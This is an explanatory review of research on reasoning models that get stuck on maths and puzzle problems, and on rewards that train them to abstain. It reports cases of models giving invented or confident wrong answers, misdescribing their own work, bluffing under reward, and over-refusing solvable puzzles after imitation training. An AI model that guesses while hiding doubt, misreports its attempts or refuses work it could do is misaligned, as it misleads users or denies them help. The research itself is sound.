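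#### Separating a working trace from a looping one

Counting missing answers as wrong can push a score below random guessing. Huang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Put the World Back*, asked GLM-5.3-Flash to put news events in order by choosing one of four sequences. When they removed all dates and times from the prompt, accuracy fell to 12%, compared with 25% for random choice. In 42% of the runs, which the researchers counted as wrong, the model reached its limit of 22,000 tokens without favouring any option.

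A language model classified how each unfinished trace ended. The same categories would be useful in mathematics, because the right response to a missing answer may depend on how the trace ended.

| Code | What the trace was doing at the limit | What a higher limit might change |
|---|---|---|
| Still working | Producing new analysis | The model might find an answer |
| Answer reopened | Rechecking a conclusion it had already stated | The model might confirm or abandon that answer |
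| Output cut off | Writing up an answer it had settled on | The model would probably finish |
| Repeating | Going over the same material without a new step | Probably little |

To make loops easier to spot, Huang and colleagues replaced purely repeated text with a count of the characters removed. If a trace fit both repetition and another code, they coded it as repetition, even if the model had stated an answer earlier. None of the codes requires the model to say it is stuck, so they can cover failures that a search for such statements would miss.

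### What mathematicians found in o3-mini's traces

Expert readers can notice a guess that the model doesn't announce. In *Beyond benchmark scores* (Ho, Denain and Glazer, 2025), 14 mathematicians read 29 full traces by o3-mini-high, an OpenAI model whose reasoning outsiders normally cannot see. The model was attempting problems from FrontierMath, a set of difficult problems whose short answers are meant to be hard to guess. OpenAI ran the tests and supplied the traces, 13 of which ended in the right answer.

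The reviewers looked for *cheesing*, in which a model essentially guesses an answer without doing all the reasoning the problem is supposed to require. In one trace, o3-mini formed a correct conjecture and used it to get the right answer without trying to prove it. Cheesing occurred in a substantial minority of the traces with right answers. It is broader than blind guessing because it includes relying on a well-supported conjecture, which may be very likely to be true.

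One reviewer wrote that the model had a few favourite ideas and made no real progress once it had exhausted them. This describes being stuck, but it is an expert's judgment about the mathematics and does not depend on the model saying it is stuck. Another reviewer found a trace in which the model had finished but kept restating that its answer was final, occasionally doubting itself and redoing the arithmetic. Counting words that express doubt would pick up much of this, even though the model was no longer searching for an answer.

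The review did not count admissions, and 29 traces would be too few for a reliable rate. Ho and colleagues also give no figures for how closely two reviewers agreed about the same trace.

### How to code admissions reliably

Word lists are easy to apply and reproduce, but they don't distinguish an admitted guess from a legitimate method. Suppose a sequence starts at 1 and each term is twice the previous one plus 1. The first terms are 1, 3, 7 and 15, so a model might write, "I guess the *n*th term is 2ⁿ − 1." It can then prove the formula, because 2(2ⁿ − 1) + 1 = 2ⁿ⁺¹ − 1. A search for "guess" would flag this valid proof. It would also flag a trace that repeats an instruction not to guess, such as the one in *Discover and Prove*.

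A model judge can take context into account. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, used one instead of keyword matching to decide whether a trace acknowledged a hint in the prompt, because a model may mention a hint in a final check without having relied on it. Similarly, the word "guess" may appear in a trace without describing how the model reached its answer.

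Cohen's kappa corrects the agreement between two coders for chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

No study here measured agreement on admissions of giving up or guessing in mathematics, but several measured it for related judgments.

| Judgment | Coders | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the reasoning behind a right answer sound? (Mang and colleagues) | Gemini 2.5 Pro and people | 88% | 0.76 (calculated from their counts) |
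| Does the trace acknowledge the hint? (Zaman and Srivastava) | gpt-oss-20b and people | 80% | – |
| How did an unfinished trace end? (Huang and colleagues) | Two models | 94% | 0.92 |
| Which method decided the answer? (Huang and colleagues) | Two models | 81% | 0.75 |
| Does the trace point out that the supplied times don't fit? (Huang and colleagues) | Two models | 83% | 0.47 |

Huang and colleagues also tried to classify some traces with keyword rules. The rules' labels agreed with a second labeller's hardly more often than chance (kappa = 0.08), so the team dropped them.

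The 94% agreement on unfinished traces is less impressive than it looks because half of the 36 traces in the sample had ended in an answer, and both models had instructions to label those "not applicable". If they did so, they agreed on 16 of the 18 traces that required a judgment, or 89%.

The last row of the table is the most relevant to admissions, because they may also be rare. The two models agreed on 30 of 36 traces, but neither had flagged most of those 30. The reported figures imply that each model flagged about seven traces and that only four of these were the same. Two coders in a study of admissions could therefore agree on 83% of traces and still disagree about nearly half of the admissions each one flagged.

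The definition of a guess also affects the count. Huang and colleagues had a code for a choice with nothing left to support it, but none of the 632 runs in their news test received it. They assigned a run to another category if it contained even a weak comparison that favoured one option, so a trace containing "I'll guess B, since it seems least unlikely" would probably not have counted as a guess.

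A study of how often models admit to guessing or giving up in mathematics could use a broad word list to find possible cases, then have people read each one in context without knowing whether the answer was right. The readers should record separately whether the model said it was guessing and whether it later found support for the answer. They should also read a random sample of the traces that the list did not flag. Suppose the list flags 500 of 10,000 traces and readers confirm 300 admissions. If they also find 4 admissions in a random 400 of the other 9,500 traces, the list probably missed about 95, giving it a recall of about 76%. But with only four cases in the sample, the number missed could plausibly be anywhere from about 25 to 240.

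## Why a stuck model still answers, and training it to say so

Most mathematics tests give "I have no solution" the same mark as a wrong answer. If training uses the same marking, guessing can't lower a stuck model's reward. Several groups have changed the rewards so that admitting failure scores higher than a wrong answer, but a model trained this way can still admit failure too rarely or too often.

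### When guessing pays

If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong answer or an abstention earns 0, a model with probability *p* of being right earns *p* points on average by answering. Guessing therefore scores better on average than abstaining whenever the model has any chance of being right, even the 1 in 1,000 chance of a random guess on an AIME problem.

If a wrong answer costs *k* points, the calculation changes:

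average score from answering = p − k × (1 − p)

This is above zero only when *p* is greater than *k*/(1 + *k*). A penalty of 1 makes answering worthwhile above a 50% chance of being right, and a penalty of 3 raises the threshold to 75%. At that penalty, a model with a 60% chance would lose 0.6 points on average by answering (0.6 − 3 × 0.4), and a model with an 80% chance would gain 0.2.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that scoring that doesn't penalize wrong answers sustains confident errors. They prove that if abstentions always get 0 and other responses get 0 or 1, abstaining is never the best choice, whatever the model believes about the answer. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they checked, including Omni-MATH and Humanity's Last Exam, give no credit for "I don't know". They propose stating a confidence threshold *t* in the instructions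 and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a mistake, which is the formula above solved for *k*. They list a penalty of 2 for a 75% threshold, but the formula gives 3. Nature published a peer-reviewed version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, in May 2026.

The argument explains why guessing raises a model's score, but not why a model guesses on problems it can never solve. Under R1-Zero's group scoring, a single lucky guess among the 16 outputs for a question scores about +3.9, and the others score about −0.26 each, whether they are wrong answers or abstentions. If all 16 fail, they earn the same reward, so training favours neither guessing nor abstaining. The habit of guessing on hopeless problems presumably carries over from problems where guesses sometimes succeed.

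### What a penalty does in training

A model with an accurate estimate of its chance of being right could apply the threshold to each question separately. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, tested whether reinforcement learning produces this behaviour. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small non-reasoning model, on school maths word problems from GSM8K. The reward was 1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know", and negative for a wrong answer.

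Before this training, 70.1% of the model's answers were right. At that accuracy, the break-even penalty for a wrong answer is 0.701/0.299, or about 2.3, where answering everything and abstaining on everything earn the same average reward. In one run, the model kept answering even though the penalty was about 2.9. Bottman and Oblomkov attribute results of this kind to accuracy rising during training, which raises the break-even penalty, but they ran no control to confirm this for this task.

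With a penalty of about 9, the model answered at most 3% of new problems by the end of both runs. That penalty corresponds to a 90% threshold, so a model that judged each problem separately would still have answered the ones it nearly always got right. The model seems to have learned to abstain in general rather than to tell easy problems from hard ones.

Smaller changes in the reward can have a more gradual effect. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that as the reward for "I don't know" rose, a two-billion-parameter model abstained on more of the MATH problems it would otherwise have answered wrongly. The model had first learned from examples of abstaining on questions it got wrong.

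### Traces that notice an unanswerable question

Problems with missing information are a good test of whether a model's doubts reach the user, because abstaining is clearly the right response. Fan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking*, removed one number from each of 582 GSM8K problems and checked that people could no longer solve them. They also wrote 50 formulas with undefined variables, such as "What is the value of ln(a + b)?" GPT-4o judged whether any step of the trace contained a suspicion that the question had no solution, and whether the final answer identified the gap and declined to answer or asked for the missing information.

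| Model | GSM8K: suspected in trace | GSM8K: abstained | Formulas: suspected in trace | Formulas: abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 95.5% | 16.5% | 100% | 6% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 83.3% | 24.6% | 100% | 42% |
| s1.1-32B | 100% | 16.0% | 100% | 18% |

R1 first indicated that the altered GSM8K problems might be flawed around the second step, but its responses averaged 3,246 tokens, compared with 1,226 for the intact versions. GPT-4o, a non-reasoning model, used about 200 tokens and abstained on 46.9% of the altered problems. OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model, abstained on 55.7%, so writing a reasoning trace does not prevent abstention.

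R1 abstained on only 0.2% of the intact problems, so an abstention in its final answer reliably indicated a faulty question, but it often failed to abstain on faulty ones. R1 expressed suspicion in its trace for most of the faulty problems, but Fan and colleagues do not report how often it also suspected intact ones, so the precision of this signal is unknown. Words such as "perhaps", "maybe" and "might" were about ten times more common in R1's responses to the faulty problems, though those responses were also 2.6 times longer.

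In *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested five models on harder mathematics problems with missing or contradictory information. The prompt told the models to reply "I don't know" and give a reason if a question was unsolvable, but they abstained on only 17% to 54% of the unanswerable questions.

One failed response invented a $9.99 handling charge to calculate the savings on an appliance. In another trace, the model had to evaluate [(1 ⊗ 2) ⊗ 3] − [1 ⊗ (2 ⊗ 3)] without a definition of the operation ⊗. Its output included a remark that information might be missing, but kept returning to the wording of the problem. R1-Distill-Llama-8B gave an invented answer in 28% of responses and reached no conclusion within 10,000 tokens in 55%, so its most common failure did not mislead the user with an answer.

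To test whether the models recognised the fault in the question before they failed, Liu and colleagues stopped the traces at points such as "wait" and asked for an immediate answer. In more than half of the traces that had never concluded, the model could then abstain correctly. It could also often explain, when asked, why the question was unanswerable. But asking for that explanation reveals that there is a fault, so a correct explanation doesn't establish that the model had already found it.

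A probe of the models' internal activity, used without such a prompt, provides better evidence. By the end of the trace, it separated answerable from unanswerable questions with over 80% accuracy for most models.

### Interrupting the trace

Liu and colleagues then used the probe to decide when to intervene. When the probe indicated that a question was probably unanswerable, the software warned in the trace that information might be missing and told the model to stop and write "I don't know" if it was. The table gives the results for 284 unanswerable and 284 answerable questions.

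| Model | Abstained on unanswerable: before | After | Right on answerable: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 16.9% | 60.9% | 62.0% | 60.9% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 21.1% | 73.9% | 69.7% | 67.3% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 37.0% | 74.3% | 70.4% | 68.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 47.2% | 75.3% | 60.9% | 61.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | 54.2% | 78.2% | 66.6% | 65.0% |

When the software cut the trace short without the warning, Qwen3-8B's invented answers rose from 17% to 30% of responses. A model that has to finish early may make an assumption in order to answer unless its instructions explicitly allow it to abstain.

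Another remedy uses the trace after the model has finished. In *Answering the Wrong Question*, Gourabathina, Padhi and colleagues (2026) had a model reconstruct the user's question from the trace alone, then compared the reconstruction with the original. If the two differ, the model has probably answered a different question, as it does when it invents a handling charge, and the system abstains. This method decided when to abstain better than the best of five other methods in 33 of 36 combinations of model and dataset.

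It is less clear why this method would detect a model that understood a problem but got stuck, because a question reconstructed from R1's "penne" trace would probably match the original puzzle. But the method also did well on tests where every question has an answer, so it may detect more than misread questions.

### Whether leaving out an admission is dishonest

One argument for calling the omission dishonest is that it misleads the user, whatever the model intended. R1's confident "penne" answer implies that the model had worked the word out, and a reader who had seen "No. I give up" in the trace would have treated it very differently. The "queueing" case also shows that some doubt can reach the final answer.

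The opposing view is that the trace is scratch work. People do not normally include every abandoned idea in a finished solution, and R1's correct answer to the robe problem was clearer without its hesitations. The trace may also be a poor record of how the model reached its answer, and Gourabathina and colleagues cite several studies that question whether written reasoning reflects that process. If it doesn't, "I give up" may describe the model's state no better than the confident answer does.

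The scratch-work view is a good reason to leave out doubts that the model later resolved, but it doesn't adequately defend the "penne" answer, which contains false statements about the word as well as an omission. Whether those statements were lies depends on whether the model still represented the answer as unsupported when it wrote them.

Bottman and Oblomkov provide some evidence from a simpler task, in which they trained models to decide whether a conclusion followed from a set of facts and rules. They rewarded the models for saying that it did, even without a valid proof. Ten of the trained models ended up saying so almost every time. Their internal activity still distinguished true cases from false ones, since a probe fitted to the original model ranked the cases in these models with an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.99.

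But the false cases had also moved towards the true ones on the probe's scale. With its original cutoff, the probe would have classified 55% to 98% of the false cases as true. Bottman and Oblomkov call the behaviour bluffing because the two kinds of case could still be told apart. The shift could also mean that training changed how the model represented these cases as well as what it reported. Neither reading can be applied directly to R1, because nobody has examined its internal activity on the puzzles in this way.

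### The Countdown puzzles

*Knowing When to Quit* (Guan, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct attempt to make stuck models abstain. It uses Countdown, a puzzle in which the solver combines given whole numbers by addition, subtraction, multiplication and division to reach a target. The puzzle gets harder with more numbers. It needs no factual knowledge, so a failure reflects a limit in the model's reasoning. (Another 2026 paper with the same main title adds a special token that lets a model abstain midway through its reasoning.)

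In the tests, five open-weight models attempted puzzles with three to eight numbers. Without a prompt inviting them to admit failure, the models essentially never abstained (declined to answer because they had no solution), although DeepSeek-V3.2 expressed doubt in under 1% of cases. With such a prompt, more than 80% of the futile attempts on the hardest puzzles still ended without an abstention, and gpt-oss-120b never abstained.

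Of the failures, 57% to 68%, depending on the number of inputs, were plausible derivations with a hidden error. Another 30% to 40% kept proposing new attempts without end, and the rest repeated the same steps. In one plausible failure, the model had to make 17 from 8, 12, 74, 88, 74, 67, 10 and 6, using each number once. It offered

(67 − (8 × 6 + 12 / 6)) + (74 − 74) × (88 − 10)

The expression does equal 17, but it uses the 6 twice. When checking its work, the model listed the 6 as "used once" and marked the answer correct. Neither a search for admissions nor a check of the arithmetic would catch this error.

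Guan and colleagues also measured how well Qwen3-32B, when prompted, chose which puzzles to refuse. They counted a puzzle as solvable if the model got it right in more than half of repeated attempts. In 20% of cases the model answered when it should have refused, and in 3.4% it refused when it should have answered. On the hardest puzzles, it refused fewer than 30% of those it could not solve and about 10% of those it could. The prompt therefore made the model more cautious without making it much better at recognising its failures.

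### Rewriting failures as refusals

Their method, CaRL, gives +1 for a correct answer, 0 for a refusal and −1 for a wrong answer. By the earlier formula, this makes answering worthwhile when the chance of being correct is above 50%. But the reward has little effect if the model never refuses, because when a group contains only right and wrong answers, group scoring produces the same scores from rewards of +1 and −1 as from rewards of 1 and 0.

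CaRL therefore creates the missing refusals. For every failed attempt, it keeps the trace up to the final answer, adds an opening such as "Sorry, I cannot solve this problem", and prompts the model to summarize how far it got. It gives this edited copy a reward of 0 and adds it to the training batch alongside the original failure.

The next table shows how this works for a group of 16 attempts, assuming the model writes no refusals of its own. The scores come from the group formula used for R1-Zero.

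| Right answers out of 16 | Score of a right answer | Score of a rewritten refusal | Score of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 4 | +1.84 | +0.41 | −1.02 |
| 8 | +1.22 | 0 | −1.22 |
| 12 | +0.75 | −0.50 | −1.75 |

Training encourages refusal on puzzles the model usually fails and discourages it on puzzles the model usually solves. The model also learns from puzzles where all 16 attempts fail, which it cannot do with the simpler reward.

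Guan and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B on Countdown puzzles with four, six and eight numbers, then tested both models on new Countdown puzzles and on Sudoku, which was not in the training data. The *futile rate* is the share of failures in which the model gave a wrong answer instead of refusing. "Standard training" treats refusals and wrong answers alike. "Reward only" uses the new reward without rewritten failures. "Imitation" trains the model on examples of correct answers and valid refusals.

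| Model and training | Countdown: right | Refused | Futile rate | Sudoku: right | Refused | Futile rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, original | 59.7% | 13.9% | 65.5% | 46.9% | 10.6% | 89.4% |
| 8B, standard training | 64.1% | 0.3% | 99.0% | 43.3% | 13.1% | 85.0% |
| 8B, reward only | 62.7% | 0.5% | 99.0% | 44.6% | 12.1% | 86.0% |
| 8B, imitation | 59.1% | 35.2% | 17.0% | 0% | 95.3% | 5.0% |
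| 8B, CaRL | 61.0% | 37.2% | 7.0% | 46.3% | 36.6% | 43.0% |
| 14B, original | 63.3% | 7.9% | 78.6% | 50.8% | 18.6% | 80.5% |
| 14B, standard training | 56.4% | 2.2% | 95.0% | 43.6% | 13.1% | 83.0% |
| 14B, reward only | 68.2% | 24.6% | 23.0% | 48.4% | 14.0% | 79.0% |
| 14B, imitation | 63.1% | 31.3% | 15.0% | 0% | 90.5% | 10.0% |
| 14B, CaRL | 67.3% | 32.5% | 1.0% | 44.9% | 38.9% | 36.0% |

CaRL greatly reduced wrong answers on Countdown without lowering accuracy. The 8B model needed the rewritten failures, since the reward alone left its futile rate at 99%. The 14B model learned much from the reward alone, although it had originally refused less often than the 8B model. On Sudoku, CaRL roughly halved the futile rate for both models, so some of what they learned carried over to another puzzle.

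The original models' refusal rates of 13.9% and 7.9% conflict with the paper's statement that models never refuse without prompting. The test prompt may have invited refusals, but Guan and colleagues do not explain the difference. Some of the futile rates also don't match the other columns. For the 8B model with CaRL, 61.0% right and 37.2% refused would leave 1.8% wrong, which gives a futile rate of 4.7% instead of the reported 7.0%. The improvement is large with either figure.

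#### Solvable problems that the models refused

Guan and colleagues did not count how many solvable problems the models refused after training. Stable accuracy doesn't rule out such refusals, because a model could refuse some puzzles it used to solve while learning to solve others. With CaRL, the 8B model's accuracy on Countdown was 3.1 percentage points lower than with standard training, and the 14B model's accuracy on Sudoku was 5.9 points lower. Some of these losses could come from refusing puzzles the models could have solved.

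The results of imitation training are much clearer. Both models had solved about half of the Sudoku puzzles before it, but afterwards they refused over 90% and solved none. They had probably learned to refuse long or unfamiliar problems rather than ones they could not solve.

The paper's own example of a good refusal involves a puzzle that has a solution. The target was 151, from 99, 68, 52, 37, 65, 8, 90 and 44, and one solution is

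(65 + 90) + (44 − 8 × (52 + 37)) / (99 + 68)

Refusing may still have been sensible if the model would have failed on most attempts. But it wrote that its closest attempt "nearly reached the target", although the expression it gave equals 89, which is 62 too low. The reward requires a refusal phrase but does not check how the model then describes its attempt, so a trained refusal can come with an inaccurate explanation.

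On ordinary tests, the 8B model's accuracy fell slightly, from 75.4% to 74.6% on the 2024 AIME and from 59.9% to 58.3% on GPQA. Judging from the paper's reliability scores, which give half credit for a refusal, the trained model refused about 8% of the AIME attempts and 19% of the GPQA attempts. Refusing therefore carried over only weakly to competition mathematics, since about two thirds of the model's AIME failures were still wrong answers rather than refusals, compared with 7% of its Countdown failures.

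### Rewards that vary with the problem

Other schemes vary the reward for abstaining from question to question. *TIAR* (2026) starts from the same +1/0/−1 reward and argues that its fixed 50% threshold ignores how difficult a question is. It instead gives +1 for abstaining when all of the model's attempts at a question fail, 0 when half succeed, and −1 when all succeed. The threshold stays at 50%, because abstaining still beats answering only when fewer than half of the attempts succeed. But the difference in reward between the two choices is larger, which should push the model more strongly towards abstaining on very hard questions and answering easy ones.

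*Abstain-R1* (2026) rewards the explanation as well. On an unanswerable question, "I don't know" earns 0.3, or 1 if the model also identifies the missing information. On an answerable question, a right answer earns 1, a wrong answer earns 0, and "I don't know" earns −1.

When a model couldn't solve a question even if it were answerable, whether it should abstain depends on how likely the question is to be unanswerable. If the model can identify what is missing, abstaining is the better choice when that chance is above 50%. If it can't, the chance must be above 77%, the point at which the expected reward (0.3 × 0.77) roughly equals the expected penalty of 0.23. The scheme therefore discourages models from abstaining when they can't identify what is missing.

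The reward also penalizes a model for admitting it is stuck on a hard but solvable problem, because an admission loses a point and a wrong guess loses none. R1's "I don't know" in the "queueing" trace would have earned −1 if it had appeared in its final answer. Training a model to report faulty questions with this reward can therefore make it less likely to report its own failures.

### Separate reports of shortcuts

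In all of these schemes, the admission replaces an answer that might have scored higher. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an early method that avoids this trade-off by having the model write a separate report, called a confession, after its main answer. The report covers whether the model broke instructions or took unintended shortcuts.

In a post quoted by Willison (2026), four OpenAI researchers explain that the reward for the confession depends only on its honesty. The model keeps the reward for its main answer even if the confession reveals that it cheated. The researchers compare this to an anonymous tip line and hypothesize that models trained this way will learn to confess as honestly as possible.

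If a stuck model were trained this way, it could give the user both a guess and a statement that it was a guess. The model would lose nothing by adding the statement, so there would be no threshold like the ones above. But the method works only if an honest report is the easiest way to earn the confession reward. If the grader can't tell whether the model guessed, a false report of careful work might earn just as much.

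It also requires the model to detect that something went wrong. The blogger abhishuoza, who repeated the method on a small scale, found that honesty depended heavily on the model's ability to check its own work. A model that fails to detect that it broke the rule of using each Countdown number once can't report the error. Reporting should be much easier for a model that wrote "I give up" shortly before answering, but neither account includes a test of this on hard mathematics problems.

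### Whether trained admissions stay informative

No published study appears to have measured how well phrases such as "I'm stuck" in the reasoning trace predict errors before and after training that rewards or penalizes those phrases. The available evidence covers abstentions and similar statements in final answers.

Training that gives no advantage to abstaining can remove these statements almost completely. Qwen3-8B refused in about 34% of its Countdown failures before standard training and in 1% afterwards. The trained model still got more than a third of the puzzles wrong, so the rarity of refusals didn't mean its answers were reliable.

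Rewarding admissions too generously causes the opposite problem. Bottman and Oblomkov trained two models to judge whether short programs were correct, and rewarded them for reporting a bug if they supplied an input that exposed it. When the reward was high, one model accepted only 45% of correct programs, down from 80% before training, and reported bugs in 93% of faulty ones. If half of the programs are faulty, about 37% of its bug reports would be false alarms. The model that refused nearly all Sudoku puzzles after imitation training is a more extreme case, because its refusals gave almost no information about which puzzles it could have solved.

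More frequent admissions are not necessarily less accurate. Liu and colleagues' intervention made some models abstain more than three times as often on unanswerable questions. Dividing the two rates they report suggests that 85% to 92% of abstentions on these questions gave the correct reason before the intervention, and 84% to 88% did afterwards. The intervention changed the trace while the model was writing and did not retrain the model, so this result may not hold for training.

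Training could also change the wording of the traces, even when the reward covers only the final answer. CaRL rewards refusals that follow a failed search, so a trained model might write "I can't find a solution" where the original model would have written "I'll guess". It would then abstain, and the remaining guesses might come from traces where the model rarely admits being stuck or guessing. A search for "guess" or "give up" would then catch fewer of the remaining errors, even though the model had become more candid with users.
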